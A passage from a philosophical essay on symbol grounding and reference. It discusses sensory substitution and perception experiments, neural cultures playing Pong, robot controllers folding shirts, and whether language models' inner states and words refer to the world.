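If the arm is 0.6 metres long and a is 30°, a hand angle of 24° means the light is about 1.2 metres away, and an angle of 11.5° means it is about 2 metres away. The vibrator is on in both cases.

So the signal needs no spatial structure, as long as the user can combine it with information about posture. Lenay and Steiner conclude that we needn't suppose users have inner representations of space. That goes too far, because no single moment of vibration gives the distance, so something in the user must keep track of earlier arm positions and the vibration at each. They also grant that both blind and sighted users already know about space before they pick up the device.

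### Does the object really seem to be out there?

Siegle and Warren (2007), in *Distance perception in visual-to-tactile sensory substitution*, tried to distinguish perceiving a light through a device from feeling a buzz and inferring that a light caused it. They gave 31 blindfolded sighted people a light sensor on one finger and a vibrator on the back, and asked them to judge the distance of a light on a 1.93-metre track. They told 11 people to attend to cues such as the angle of the arm, and 20 to ignore them. Over 60 trials without feedback, the people told to ignore these cues became more accurate, while the others didn't improve in the same way.

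People who said the light felt more solid also made smaller errors. When 11 participants moved the sensor to the other hand, their accuracy didn't change significantly, so they hadn't just learned a habit of one arm. Siegle and Warren conclude that users perceive the distant object. The results fit that conclusion but could also have other explanations. Attending to one's arm might interfere with a skill that works better without attention, and accurate users might call the light solid because they are confident about where it is.

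All these people knew there was an object to find. *There is something out there* (Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment with 60 blindfolded students who knew only that they would hear new sounds. A webcam hidden on top of their headphones filmed a glowing object in a dark room, and software turned the picture into sound. For 48 of the students, the sounds depended on their movements. The other 12 heard recordings from earlier participants. Everyone then rated seven explanations of the sounds from 0 to 10.

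The 48 students gave an average of 5.3 to explanations that involved their movements and 1.4 to those that didn't. The 12 who heard recordings gave averages of 2.3 and 6.7. But the true explanation, that a device was filming an object and turning its image into sound, got only 5.2 from the 48. They preferred the idea that sensors on their head and hand controlled the sound directly. After they moved a sheet of cardboard up and down in front of their faces, which interrupted the sound, the true explanation rose to 7.3 and became the favourite.

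Participants noticed that the sounds depended on their own movements more readily than they inferred a distant object, and blocking the signal helped them infer one. Auvray and colleagues also discuss a 1986 experiment by William Epstein and others, in which uninformed people felt a camera's picture as vibrations on one finger. These people noticed that the vibrations were linked to their movements but never arrived at the idea of an outside object. However, both experiments measured which explanation people found plausible, and someone can believe that a distant lamp is causing a sound without hearing the sound as a lamp.

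Recent research hasn't removed this difficulty. After two hours with a vibrating glove, the users in *The Unfolding Space Glove* (2022) did not report perceiving objects in space instead of vibrations, although their remarks suggested that this change was beginning. *Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (2026) warns that its test scores aren't direct evidence of what its participants experienced. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an emerging consensus that using such devices feels partly like touch or hearing, partly like sight, and not quite the same as either. It adds that people with sensory impairments hardly use the devices, because of their design or the effort they take.

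Bilal, Bongers and Jacobs (2026) note in *Specificity and flexibility in sensory substitution* that gloves of this kind enable people to grasp objects. People can therefore learn a new code and use it to deal with things at a distance. But this doesn't show that using a code in this way is enough for reference, because people already have thoughts about the world when they learn the code. A woman blind from birth who recognises a coffee cup through the vibrators has handled cups all her life, so she has to connect the new signals with thoughts that are already about cups. The robot has no such thoughts, and the puzzle is how its state C could be about cups without them.

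### Kittens, prisms and self-movement

On O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory, people need to control the camera to master how its signals change with movement. Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, argues that control matters only for the information it provides. Someone who feels a pattern on her back normally has every reason to think that something is touching her there. If the pattern changes whenever she turns a camera, that explanation becomes unlikely. She also knows which way the camera is pointing, so she can work out where an object is relative to her body. In principle, she could get the same information without moving the camera herself.

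The classic evidence for the importance of self-movement is a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein of ten pairs of kittens raised in the dark. For three hours a day, they put each pair in a lit cylinder with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness while a system of bars moved the other in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked later stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The gondola kittens did neither, but they recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light.

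Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) review the objections in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that both kittens might have seen the same things, and that the passive one hadn't learned which movements went with what it saw. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens that couldn't walk around still responded properly to the apparent drop if they had watched moving toy cars or could switch their own cart on. Walk's team concluded that kittens need to pay attention to a changing scene but don't need to produce the change themselves. But these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so they had some experience of how movement changes what they see.

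A similar experiment in 2017 used virtual reality with mice. The visual cortex developed differently in mice whose view didn't depend on their own running. But as Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out, what those mice saw wasn't regularly related to what their legs did, so they lacked both control over their view and a regular pattern to learn.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin tested people who felt the same pattern of vibrations as a partner but did not control the movement that produced it. They seated 35 pairs of people at opposite sides of a box. Each person held a device that vibrated with a strength that depended on its distance from an object above it. A bar joined the two devices, so when one person moved, the other's hand moved too and both felt the same vibrations. Participants had to say which of two objects was wider, one 5 centimetres across and the other 8. Those in control were right 70.8%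 of the time and those who were moved 72.1%, which is not a significant difference. However, several participants said they had just counted how long each vibration lasted. The experiment therefore shows that people can do this task without controlling the movement, but is weaker evidence about whether they perceive the objects in the same way as people who do control it.

Experiments with prisms that shift a person's view to one side support Briscoe more clearly. Held and Hein found that people adapted if they moved their own hand while watching it, but not if an experimenter moved it. Briscoe cites later studies in which people adapted when someone else moved the hand, and even when it stayed still, as long as there was an obvious conflict between where they saw the hand and where they felt it. Moving the hand themselves makes this conflict more precise, because people can feel the position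 of a hand more accurately when they are moving it. This evidence suggests that acting is an excellent way to learn what signals indicate, but not the only way.

### Children who could see for the first time

In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who knew a cube and a globe by touch, could tell them apart by sight alone on first seeing them. The question is relevant to C because the answer depends on whether two codes for the same shape share something that a perceiver can recognise without learning.

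*The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who were born blind and had been treated by surgery. According to a University of Utah summary, they were tested within two days of surgery, when their eyesight was about 20/160, good enough to see objects. The researchers used pairs of large plastic shapes on a plain background. A patient felt or saw one shape and then had to pick it out from the pair.

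The patients were 98% correct when they used only touch and 92% correct when they used only sight. When they felt a shape and then had to find it by sight, they scored 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that they acquired the skill within days, and Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reports that some of them scored about 80% when the researchers tested them again. The neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone told a reporter that "they're not starting from zero," and thought they had improved too fast for much rewiring of the brain.

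The first result suggests that the link between felt and seen shapes has to be learned. Critics reply that the patients may not yet have seen the shapes properly. Someone can match two pictures by a single detail, such as a notch in the outline, without seeing either as a solid object. If the patients did that, they failed to match seen shapes to felt ones because they had no visual impression of the whole shape. Their quick improvement is consistent with both explanations, since in those few days they could have learned to see shapes or learned which sights go with which touch sensations.

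Other species may also differ. In 2024 Elisabetta Versace and colleagues reported that chicks that spent their first day in darkness with either smooth or bumpy objects responded differently to those objects when they first saw them. If evolution can build in a link between touch and sight, a creature needn't learn every link. The children's results show only that people can learn such a link quickly when they can already recognise the objects by touch.

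### Ferrets with eyes connected to the auditory brain

Impulses from the eye and the ear are very similar, so an impulse might contribute to seeing because it reaches the visual part of the brain. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this in newborn ferrets, whose nerve connections are still growing. The researchers destroyed some of the places where fibres from the eye normally end and cut off the ears' input to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and formed a map of the visual field, though their arrangement was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex.

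In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur published a test of how such animals treat these signals. They had rewired one half of each ferret's brain. They taught the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward after a flash of light and to another after a sound, showing the lights only where the normal half of the brain would process them. When they then showed lights that only the rewired half could register, the ferrets generally went to the spout for lights. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart with the rewired half, but the stripes had to be coarser than with normal vision.

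The ferrets' choices show that signals in the auditory cortex don't have to function as sounds. The structure of the input seems to have shaped both the cortex and how the animals used it. But the study used few animals, and each had already learned about lights through its normally wired hemisphere. The animals also showed only that they treated a flash as more like a light than a sound, which is much less than treating it as an object at a certain place.

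Briscoe describes a study in which people spent a week learning to use a device that displays a camera's picture on the tongue. When researchers then stimulated their visual cortex with magnetic pulses, sighted participants saw flashes of light, but three who had been blind from early in life and one who had gone blind later felt tingling on the tongue. Since activity in the same part of the brain produced different experiences in people with different histories, the place where a signal arrives probably does not determine by itself what the signal presents.

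### Neurons in a dish that play Pong

Brett Kagan and colleagues, many of them at the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, worked with neurons that had never belonged to a working brain with a body. In a 2022 paper in the journal *Neuron*, they describe growing about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connecting the chip to a version of the video game Pong. The system worked like this:

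1. Eight electrodes delivered pulses to the cells. Which electrode was active depended on the ball's height on the screen, and the rate of the pulses, from 4 to 40 a second, depended on how close the ball was to the paddle.
2. Software compared the cells' activity in different regions of the chip and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a short, regular burst of pulses. If it missed, they received four seconds of irregular pulses, and the game started again.

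Within five minutes, the cultures were keeping the ball in play for longer, although they still missed it often. Cultures that didn't receive this feedback didn't improve. Kagan and colleagues explain the result using active inference, a theory according to which the cells change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable.

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues meant that the cells respond to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, but most people take sentience to mean the capacity to feel. In 2023 Fuat Balci and many other researchers replied in the same journal that the experiment didn't justify claims of sentience or intelligence. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't undermine the finding about feedback.

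Unlike the people in the other experiments, the cells had no earlier thoughts about balls, so any reference would have to come from the new signals and their use. The cultures came to respond to coded signals in a way that suited the position of something outside them, even if only a simulated ball. On a theory like Shea's, which requires feedback to have stabilised a successful response, some pattern of activity might therefore represent where the ball is. But the experimenters chose the code, the regions that moved the paddle and what counted as a miss. A hit or miss affected the cells only through whether the next pulses were regular, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the pattern represented the ball's position or the pulses to come.

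Later experiments have produced more capable systems. In 2025 Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues, including members of the original team, found that cultures improved more at Pong than standard reinforcement learning programs did when both had little practice. A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, trained small clumps of mouse brain tissue to help balance a simulated pole on a cart. The tissue did better when a program chose the training pulses based on the tissue's performance, but the improvement faded after a rest.

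In early 2026 Cortical Labs showed one of its cultures playing the shooting game *Doom*, better than chance but far worse than a person. A conventional learning program helped translate the game into pulses and the cells' firing into moves. The more such a program learns, the harder it is to tell how much of the culture's performance comes from the cells learning to use the code and how much from the program adapting to the cells.

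## Evidence from robots and language models

The neurons that played Pong needed software to connect them to the game, but today's robots run on software alone, and their engineers can read every number in it. These robots test whether an agent that receives only coded signals can come to deal with things like cups and shirts. Language models are a more extreme test, because some have learned about cups entirely from text.

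### From camera images to motor commands

Most of the newest robot controllers are vision-language-action models. To build one, engineers take a neural network that has already learned from images and text and train it further to produce motor commands. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one with about five billion adjustable numbers, built by the company Physical Intelligence. It works like this:

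1. Up to four cameras send it pictures. It resizes each one to 448 by 448 pixels, or about 600,000 numbers, and a vision network turns these into a series of vectors.
2. It splits the instruction, such as "pick up the peeler", into words or parts of words and turns each into a vector.
3. It multiplies the robot's joint angles, q, by a table of learned numbers, W. The result, Wq, is a vector of the same length as the others.
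4. A large network, adapted from Google's Gemma 3 model, processes all these vectors together.
5. A smaller network uses the result to produce the next 50 motor commands, starting from random numbers and correcting them in five steps. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the cycle starts again.

A word, a patch of an image and the bend of an elbow all reach the large network as lists of numbers. This machine fits well with Searle's remark that sensors only supply more symbols.

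As with the scrambled camera, the code makes no difference in principle. If another robot scrambled its joint angles with an invertible matrix H, the controller could replace W with WH⁻¹, and every later step would stay the same. Training can find WH⁻¹ even if the controller isn't given H.

Much of the training data comes from people steering robots by remote control. Training makes the recorded commands, a, as probable as possible given the recent signals, o, and the instruction and other context, c. In other words, it maximises the average of

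log p(a | o, c)

The recordings also include clumsy and failed attempts, some by earlier controllers. People score the quality of each attempt from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and the controller receives these labels as part of its context. When the engineers run the robot, they always request quality 5 and no mistakes. They can also add pictures, generated by a separate network, of what the cameras should see once the current step has gone well. The network updates these pictures at least every four seconds.

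### New rooms, new tasks and a new body

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. They tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, where it followed series of three to six instructions much more reliably than its predecessors. It also handled unusual requests better than those models, such as a request to pick up the object someone would use to eat soup. It could wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan, although nobody had collected robot data for those tasks. It failed when it was simply told to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but could do it when a person talked it through the steps.

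The most informative test involved folding a shirt. The team had collected most of its folding data with small, light robots, and none with a longer, much heavier pair of arms. The controller succeeded in 80% of its attempts on the heavy arms. Ten experienced operators, also folding shirts with these arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6% by remote control. People who operate the small robots often tilt the gripper to hold the cloth against the table, but on the heavy arms the controller gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better.

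Folding a shirt involves different joint angles and commands on the two robots, but the shirt and the result are the same. This supports an argument like Dretske's and Schulte's that the states guiding the robot are about the cloth rather than any particular signals. The support is limited because a shirt probably looks much the same to both robots' cameras. Ai and colleagues also admit that with so much training data, they can't be sure which tasks are really new.

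Other controllers can also work with different robot bodies. Engineers can move *Qwen-VLA* (2026) to a new robot by replacing only a written description of the robot's arms, timing and commands. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's most capable model of this type, released in November.

### Which theories' conditions the robot meets

None of these results would satisfy Searle, who thinks a machine's behaviour is no evidence of intentionality once a formal program explains it. They wouldn't satisfy Horgan either, since they don't show that the robot has experiences. The controller also fails Taddeo and Floridi's condition that nobody may supply meanings from outside, because people wrote its instructions and labelled its mistakes.

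The controller partly meets Harnad's conditions. It has learned to pick out cups and shirts from their effects on its cameras, and it can act on new combinations of words, much as Harnad's system could recognise a zebra from a description. But his robotic test, T3, requires a robot to do everything that people can do with words and things. The robot is far from passing, because it fails at a fifth or more of unfamiliar household jobs.

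On function-based theories such as Millikan's and Shea's, it matters what training selected the controller's states to do. The formula above rewards matching the recorded commands, whether or not the shirt ends up folded. If an operator missed the shirt, a controller that copied the miss exactly would score perfectly. Whether shirts really got folded still shaped the controller indirectly, because people gave higher quality scores to better attempts and some recordings came from earlier controllers that engineers had trained by rewarding success, although people judged much of that success. In a 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière name this series of robots as a case where training selected inner states because they help to choose actions "that make the world come out a certain way". On Shea's theory, such selection is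 probably enough for some of the states to represent shirts.

The pictures of the near future resemble the expectations in Bickhard's theory. The part of the system that chooses the next step must also judge from the cameras whether the last step worked, which is a simple form of error detection. But the robot has no stake in whether the shirt gets folded. For van Hateren, whose theory ties aboutness to survival and reproduction, and for Müller, who suspects that computers lack desire, this would count against the claim that the robot's symbols refer to the world. Dennett would ask only whether describing the robot as trying to fold a shirt helps to predict what it does. That description does help, especially on the new arms, where repeating the old movements would have failed.

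### Instructions that the robot registers but doesn't follow

A robot's success at a task can mislead us about what guides it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four controllers, including π0.5, an earlier relative of π0.7. They placed several objects within reach and asked for an object other than the one named in the scene's original instruction.

| Controller | Setting | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
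|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5 still completed the original task in about 65% of trials in the same simulated scenes, compared with 98% with the right instruction.

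The controllers had registered the new instruction. The team trained probes, which are simple programs that read a particular fact from a network's inner states. With these, it could identify almost perfectly which object the instruction named, in both controllers it examined this way. In one example, the instruction named barbecue sauce, but the robot took the tomato sauce.

These robots had an inner state that carried nearly complete information about the named object, but the gripper hardly used it. On a purely informational theory, the state could still represent barbecue sauce. On Shea's theory, it doesn't represent barbecue sauce for the task of gripping unless the robot exploits the correlation between the state and the sauce. Shea's answer seems better if content is supposed to explain what the robot does. The result also means that a successful probe doesn't by itself show that a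 system uses the information.

The likely cause is that training data often pair each scene with a single task, so a controller can succeed by recognising the scene and ignoring the words. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports similar failures and proposes to remedy them by mixing the controller's actions with those of a version that receives no instruction. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 is better than its predecessors at following instructions that go against its training, such as putting the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. Jiang and colleagues didn't test π0.7.

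### The vector grounding problem

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a vector and uses the vectors so far to estimate what comes next. Training adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language, as these models are, can't learn meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) links their argument to Harnad's worry about symbols.

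Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version of this worry the vector grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they separate five things that people call grounding:

- *Referential grounding* connects an inner state to a thing in the world.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to inner states involved in sensing and moving.
- *Relational grounding* connects it to other words or inner states.
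- *Communicative grounding* comes from speakers adjusting to one another until they share an understanding.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects it to a store of knowledge.

They take referential grounding to be the kind that matters because only it connects directly to the world. They answer by applying function-based theories to language models. On these theories, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.

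Text can supply the information about the world, because the people who wrote it had seen cups and spilled coffee. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, from books and instruments. Selection can come from further training, in which developers reward a model for accurate answers. If a state that tracks which city is Australia's capital helps the model answer correctly, training strengthens that state because of the information it carries. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Connecting a language model to a robot contributes nothing to reference unless success in acting also shapes the model's states.

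Human raters can reward only what looks accurate to them. If they believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, they would reward the answer "Sydney". The model's state might therefore have the function of tracking what raters believe, which is another form of the distality problem. One reply uses Neander's principle, since developers use raters' judgements to get at the facts. The problem is also smaller when a computer checks the answer, for instance by running a program the model has written.

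In a comment on the 2026 summary, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers to guide successful behaviour, and he asks what makes a language model different. On function-based theories, the difference may be one of degree, and critics like Burge object that these theories imply that representations are almost everywhere. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the right target but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

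### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), give a different reason to think that a text-only model's words could refer. Suppose the only thing someone has heard about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a false rumour about what he proved. When this person repeats the rumour, the name still refers to Peano, because it was passed down through a chain of speakers that began with people who knew him. A language model also gets the name from speakers in that chain. Its text therefore differs from the line that Putnam's ant traced in the sand, which had no connection with Churchill. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled the question, because reference may also require some intention to use a name as other speakers do.

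Inheritance seems a plausible explanation of how a model's printed words refer, but it is weaker support for original intentionality. The name "Peano" in a book also refers to Peano because of its history, and books are the standard example of derived intentionality. To show that a model's inner states refer without an interpreter, one also has to say something about what the model does with the name, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do.

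Harnad rejects both approaches because he still thinks some words need a direct sensory connection. Congenitally blind people learn a great deal about colour from what others tell them, but he says in *Vector Grounding?* (Harnad, 2023) that they can do so only because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. Harnad and his colleagues found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A text-only model has no directly grounded words, so he thinks its words mean something only to its users.

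Harnad's argument shows that the model couldn't work out from definitions alone what its words refer to, but this answers only the knowledge question. The person who repeats the rumour about Peano couldn't pick him out either. Harnad can reply that such a person at least knows what people are, and he is right that the Peano case doesn't show that *every* word could be borrowed. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him. He suggests that it does so well without direct grounding with the help of regularities in language itself that appear only in very large amounts of text.

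In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could still think, for example about mathematics. If he is right, a lack of sensors doesn't prove that a language model can't think. But it doesn't follow that the model does think, or that a being without senses could think about a particular cup.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as a combination of motivation, prediction, understanding of causes and learning from experience. They argue that language models can predict without grounding, but that the other three abilities require it because an agent must be able to tell good states from bad ones and find out what its actions change. They think an agent can do this without a body. Their example is an imagined language model that lives on the internet, writes its own tools and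 has to earn a certain amount of money. It could try selling software and data processing, compare the income from each, and do more of whichever earns more, with a person handling steps such as identity checks.

This example makes it plausible that an agent can get useful feedback without arms or eyes. But Ma and Narayanan's account of motivation doesn't explain reference. A reward can make an agent prefer one signal to another without determining what either signal is about. Their agent is also connected to the outside world through an interface of text and files, and the payments it receives depend on what real customers do.

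### Colours, cities and streets

Several experiments test whether models trained on text have an inner structure that matches the world. Such a match is evidence of relational grounding, which *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also distinguishes from referential grounding.

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-trained models' vectors for colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two matched more closely than chance would predict, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Part of this difference came from how people use the words in sentences.

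Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) asked how much help a model would need to connect such a structure with something outside the text. After they gave GPT-3 a few examples of what "left" meant on a grid made of typed characters, it could often answer questions about directions that the examples hadn't covered. They also rotated the directions, so that every word named the wrong direction but the relations among the words stayed the same. GPT-3 could often answer correctly then too, but it did much worse when they assigned the words to directions at random.

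This is close to an experimental version of Putnam's argument. The model had learned how the direction words relate to one another, and this structure fitted the rotated grid as well as the ordinary one. The model needed only a few examples to choose between them. Armstrong made a similar point in 2020 with an imaginary encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a script that nobody can read. A short bilingual text would be enough to decipher the whole book, because the encyclopaedia's author knew the world. If the book were random text of the same length, the bilingual text would have to contain all the information itself.

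Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) trained probes to predict a place's location from a language model's internal activity as it processed the place's name. With the largest Llama 2 model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the positions of places around the world, but less than half for places within New York City. A probe trained without any places from one region located those places less accurately, but still better than chance. The researchers supplied the latitudes and longitudes used to train the probe, so its success doesn't show that the model itself uses the information as a map.

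Charles Jin and Martin Rinard (2024) designed a control for this problem. They trained a small model on programs that steer a simulated robot around a grid. A probe could read the robot's situation partway through a program, although the text described only the start and the end. They then assigned the instructions different meanings, so that "turn left" might mean "turn right", and trained a new probe to find the situations that would result. The new probe did worse, so the model had learned something about what the real instructions do, and the first probe hadn't worked it all out by itself.

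Tests on board games go further by changing a model's inner states. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in Othello. A probe that read the board from the network's inner states got about 2% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When they altered the state for a square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. It therefore used its board state, unlike the robots that registered the new instruction without acting on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite such research as evidence that predicting text could sometimes be enough for reference.

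Good predictions can also come from a poor model of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' answers, it included impossible streets. Closing only 1% of the streets reduced one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The networks had learned enough structure for ordinary journeys, but much less than a map would give a driver.

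### Armstrong's forecast and the mathematics of 2026

In 2020 Armstrong predicted that language models in the GPT series would level off near the best human ability because their symbols were almost certainly ungrounded. He argued that as long as a simple model of how people tend to write kept predicting their text, nothing would push training towards a much more complex model of the whole world, from physics upwards. A system that only models human writers shouldn't end up far ahead of them. As a test, he suggested giving a model all the physics papers up to 1904 and seeing whether it could come up with relativity.

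The models are still improving at mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the field's best-known open problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen without any outside force.

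So at least one of Armstrong's assumptions was wrong for these systems. Either superhuman ability doesn't require grounded symbols, or the systems have them.

The first option is easy to accept for mathematics. A computer can check a proof by its form alone, and the proofs about fluids concern mathematical functions, so finding one doesn't require recognising water. Harnad counts mathematics as manipulation of symbols by their shape, so he can accept the new results and still say that the systems' word "water" is ungrounded. Chalmers's thinker without senses could in principle have found the proofs too.

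There is also some reason to accept the second option. The systems of 2026 differ from those Armstrong was writing about, because many developers now train their models on images as well as text and reward them for results, such as a program that runs or a proof that passes a check. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on what people tend to write. Armstrong had said that a model would need pressure of this sort, such as reinforcement learning, to go beyond imitating people, and he thought it very unlikely to be enough. His forecast might still hold for a model trained purely to imitate text, but the results of 2026 don't test that.

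Training with a proof checker may ground some of a system's symbols, but only those for proofs and programs. Whether one of its states refers to cups depends on what the system learned from text and pictures of cups, and on whether that state guides what it says or does about them.
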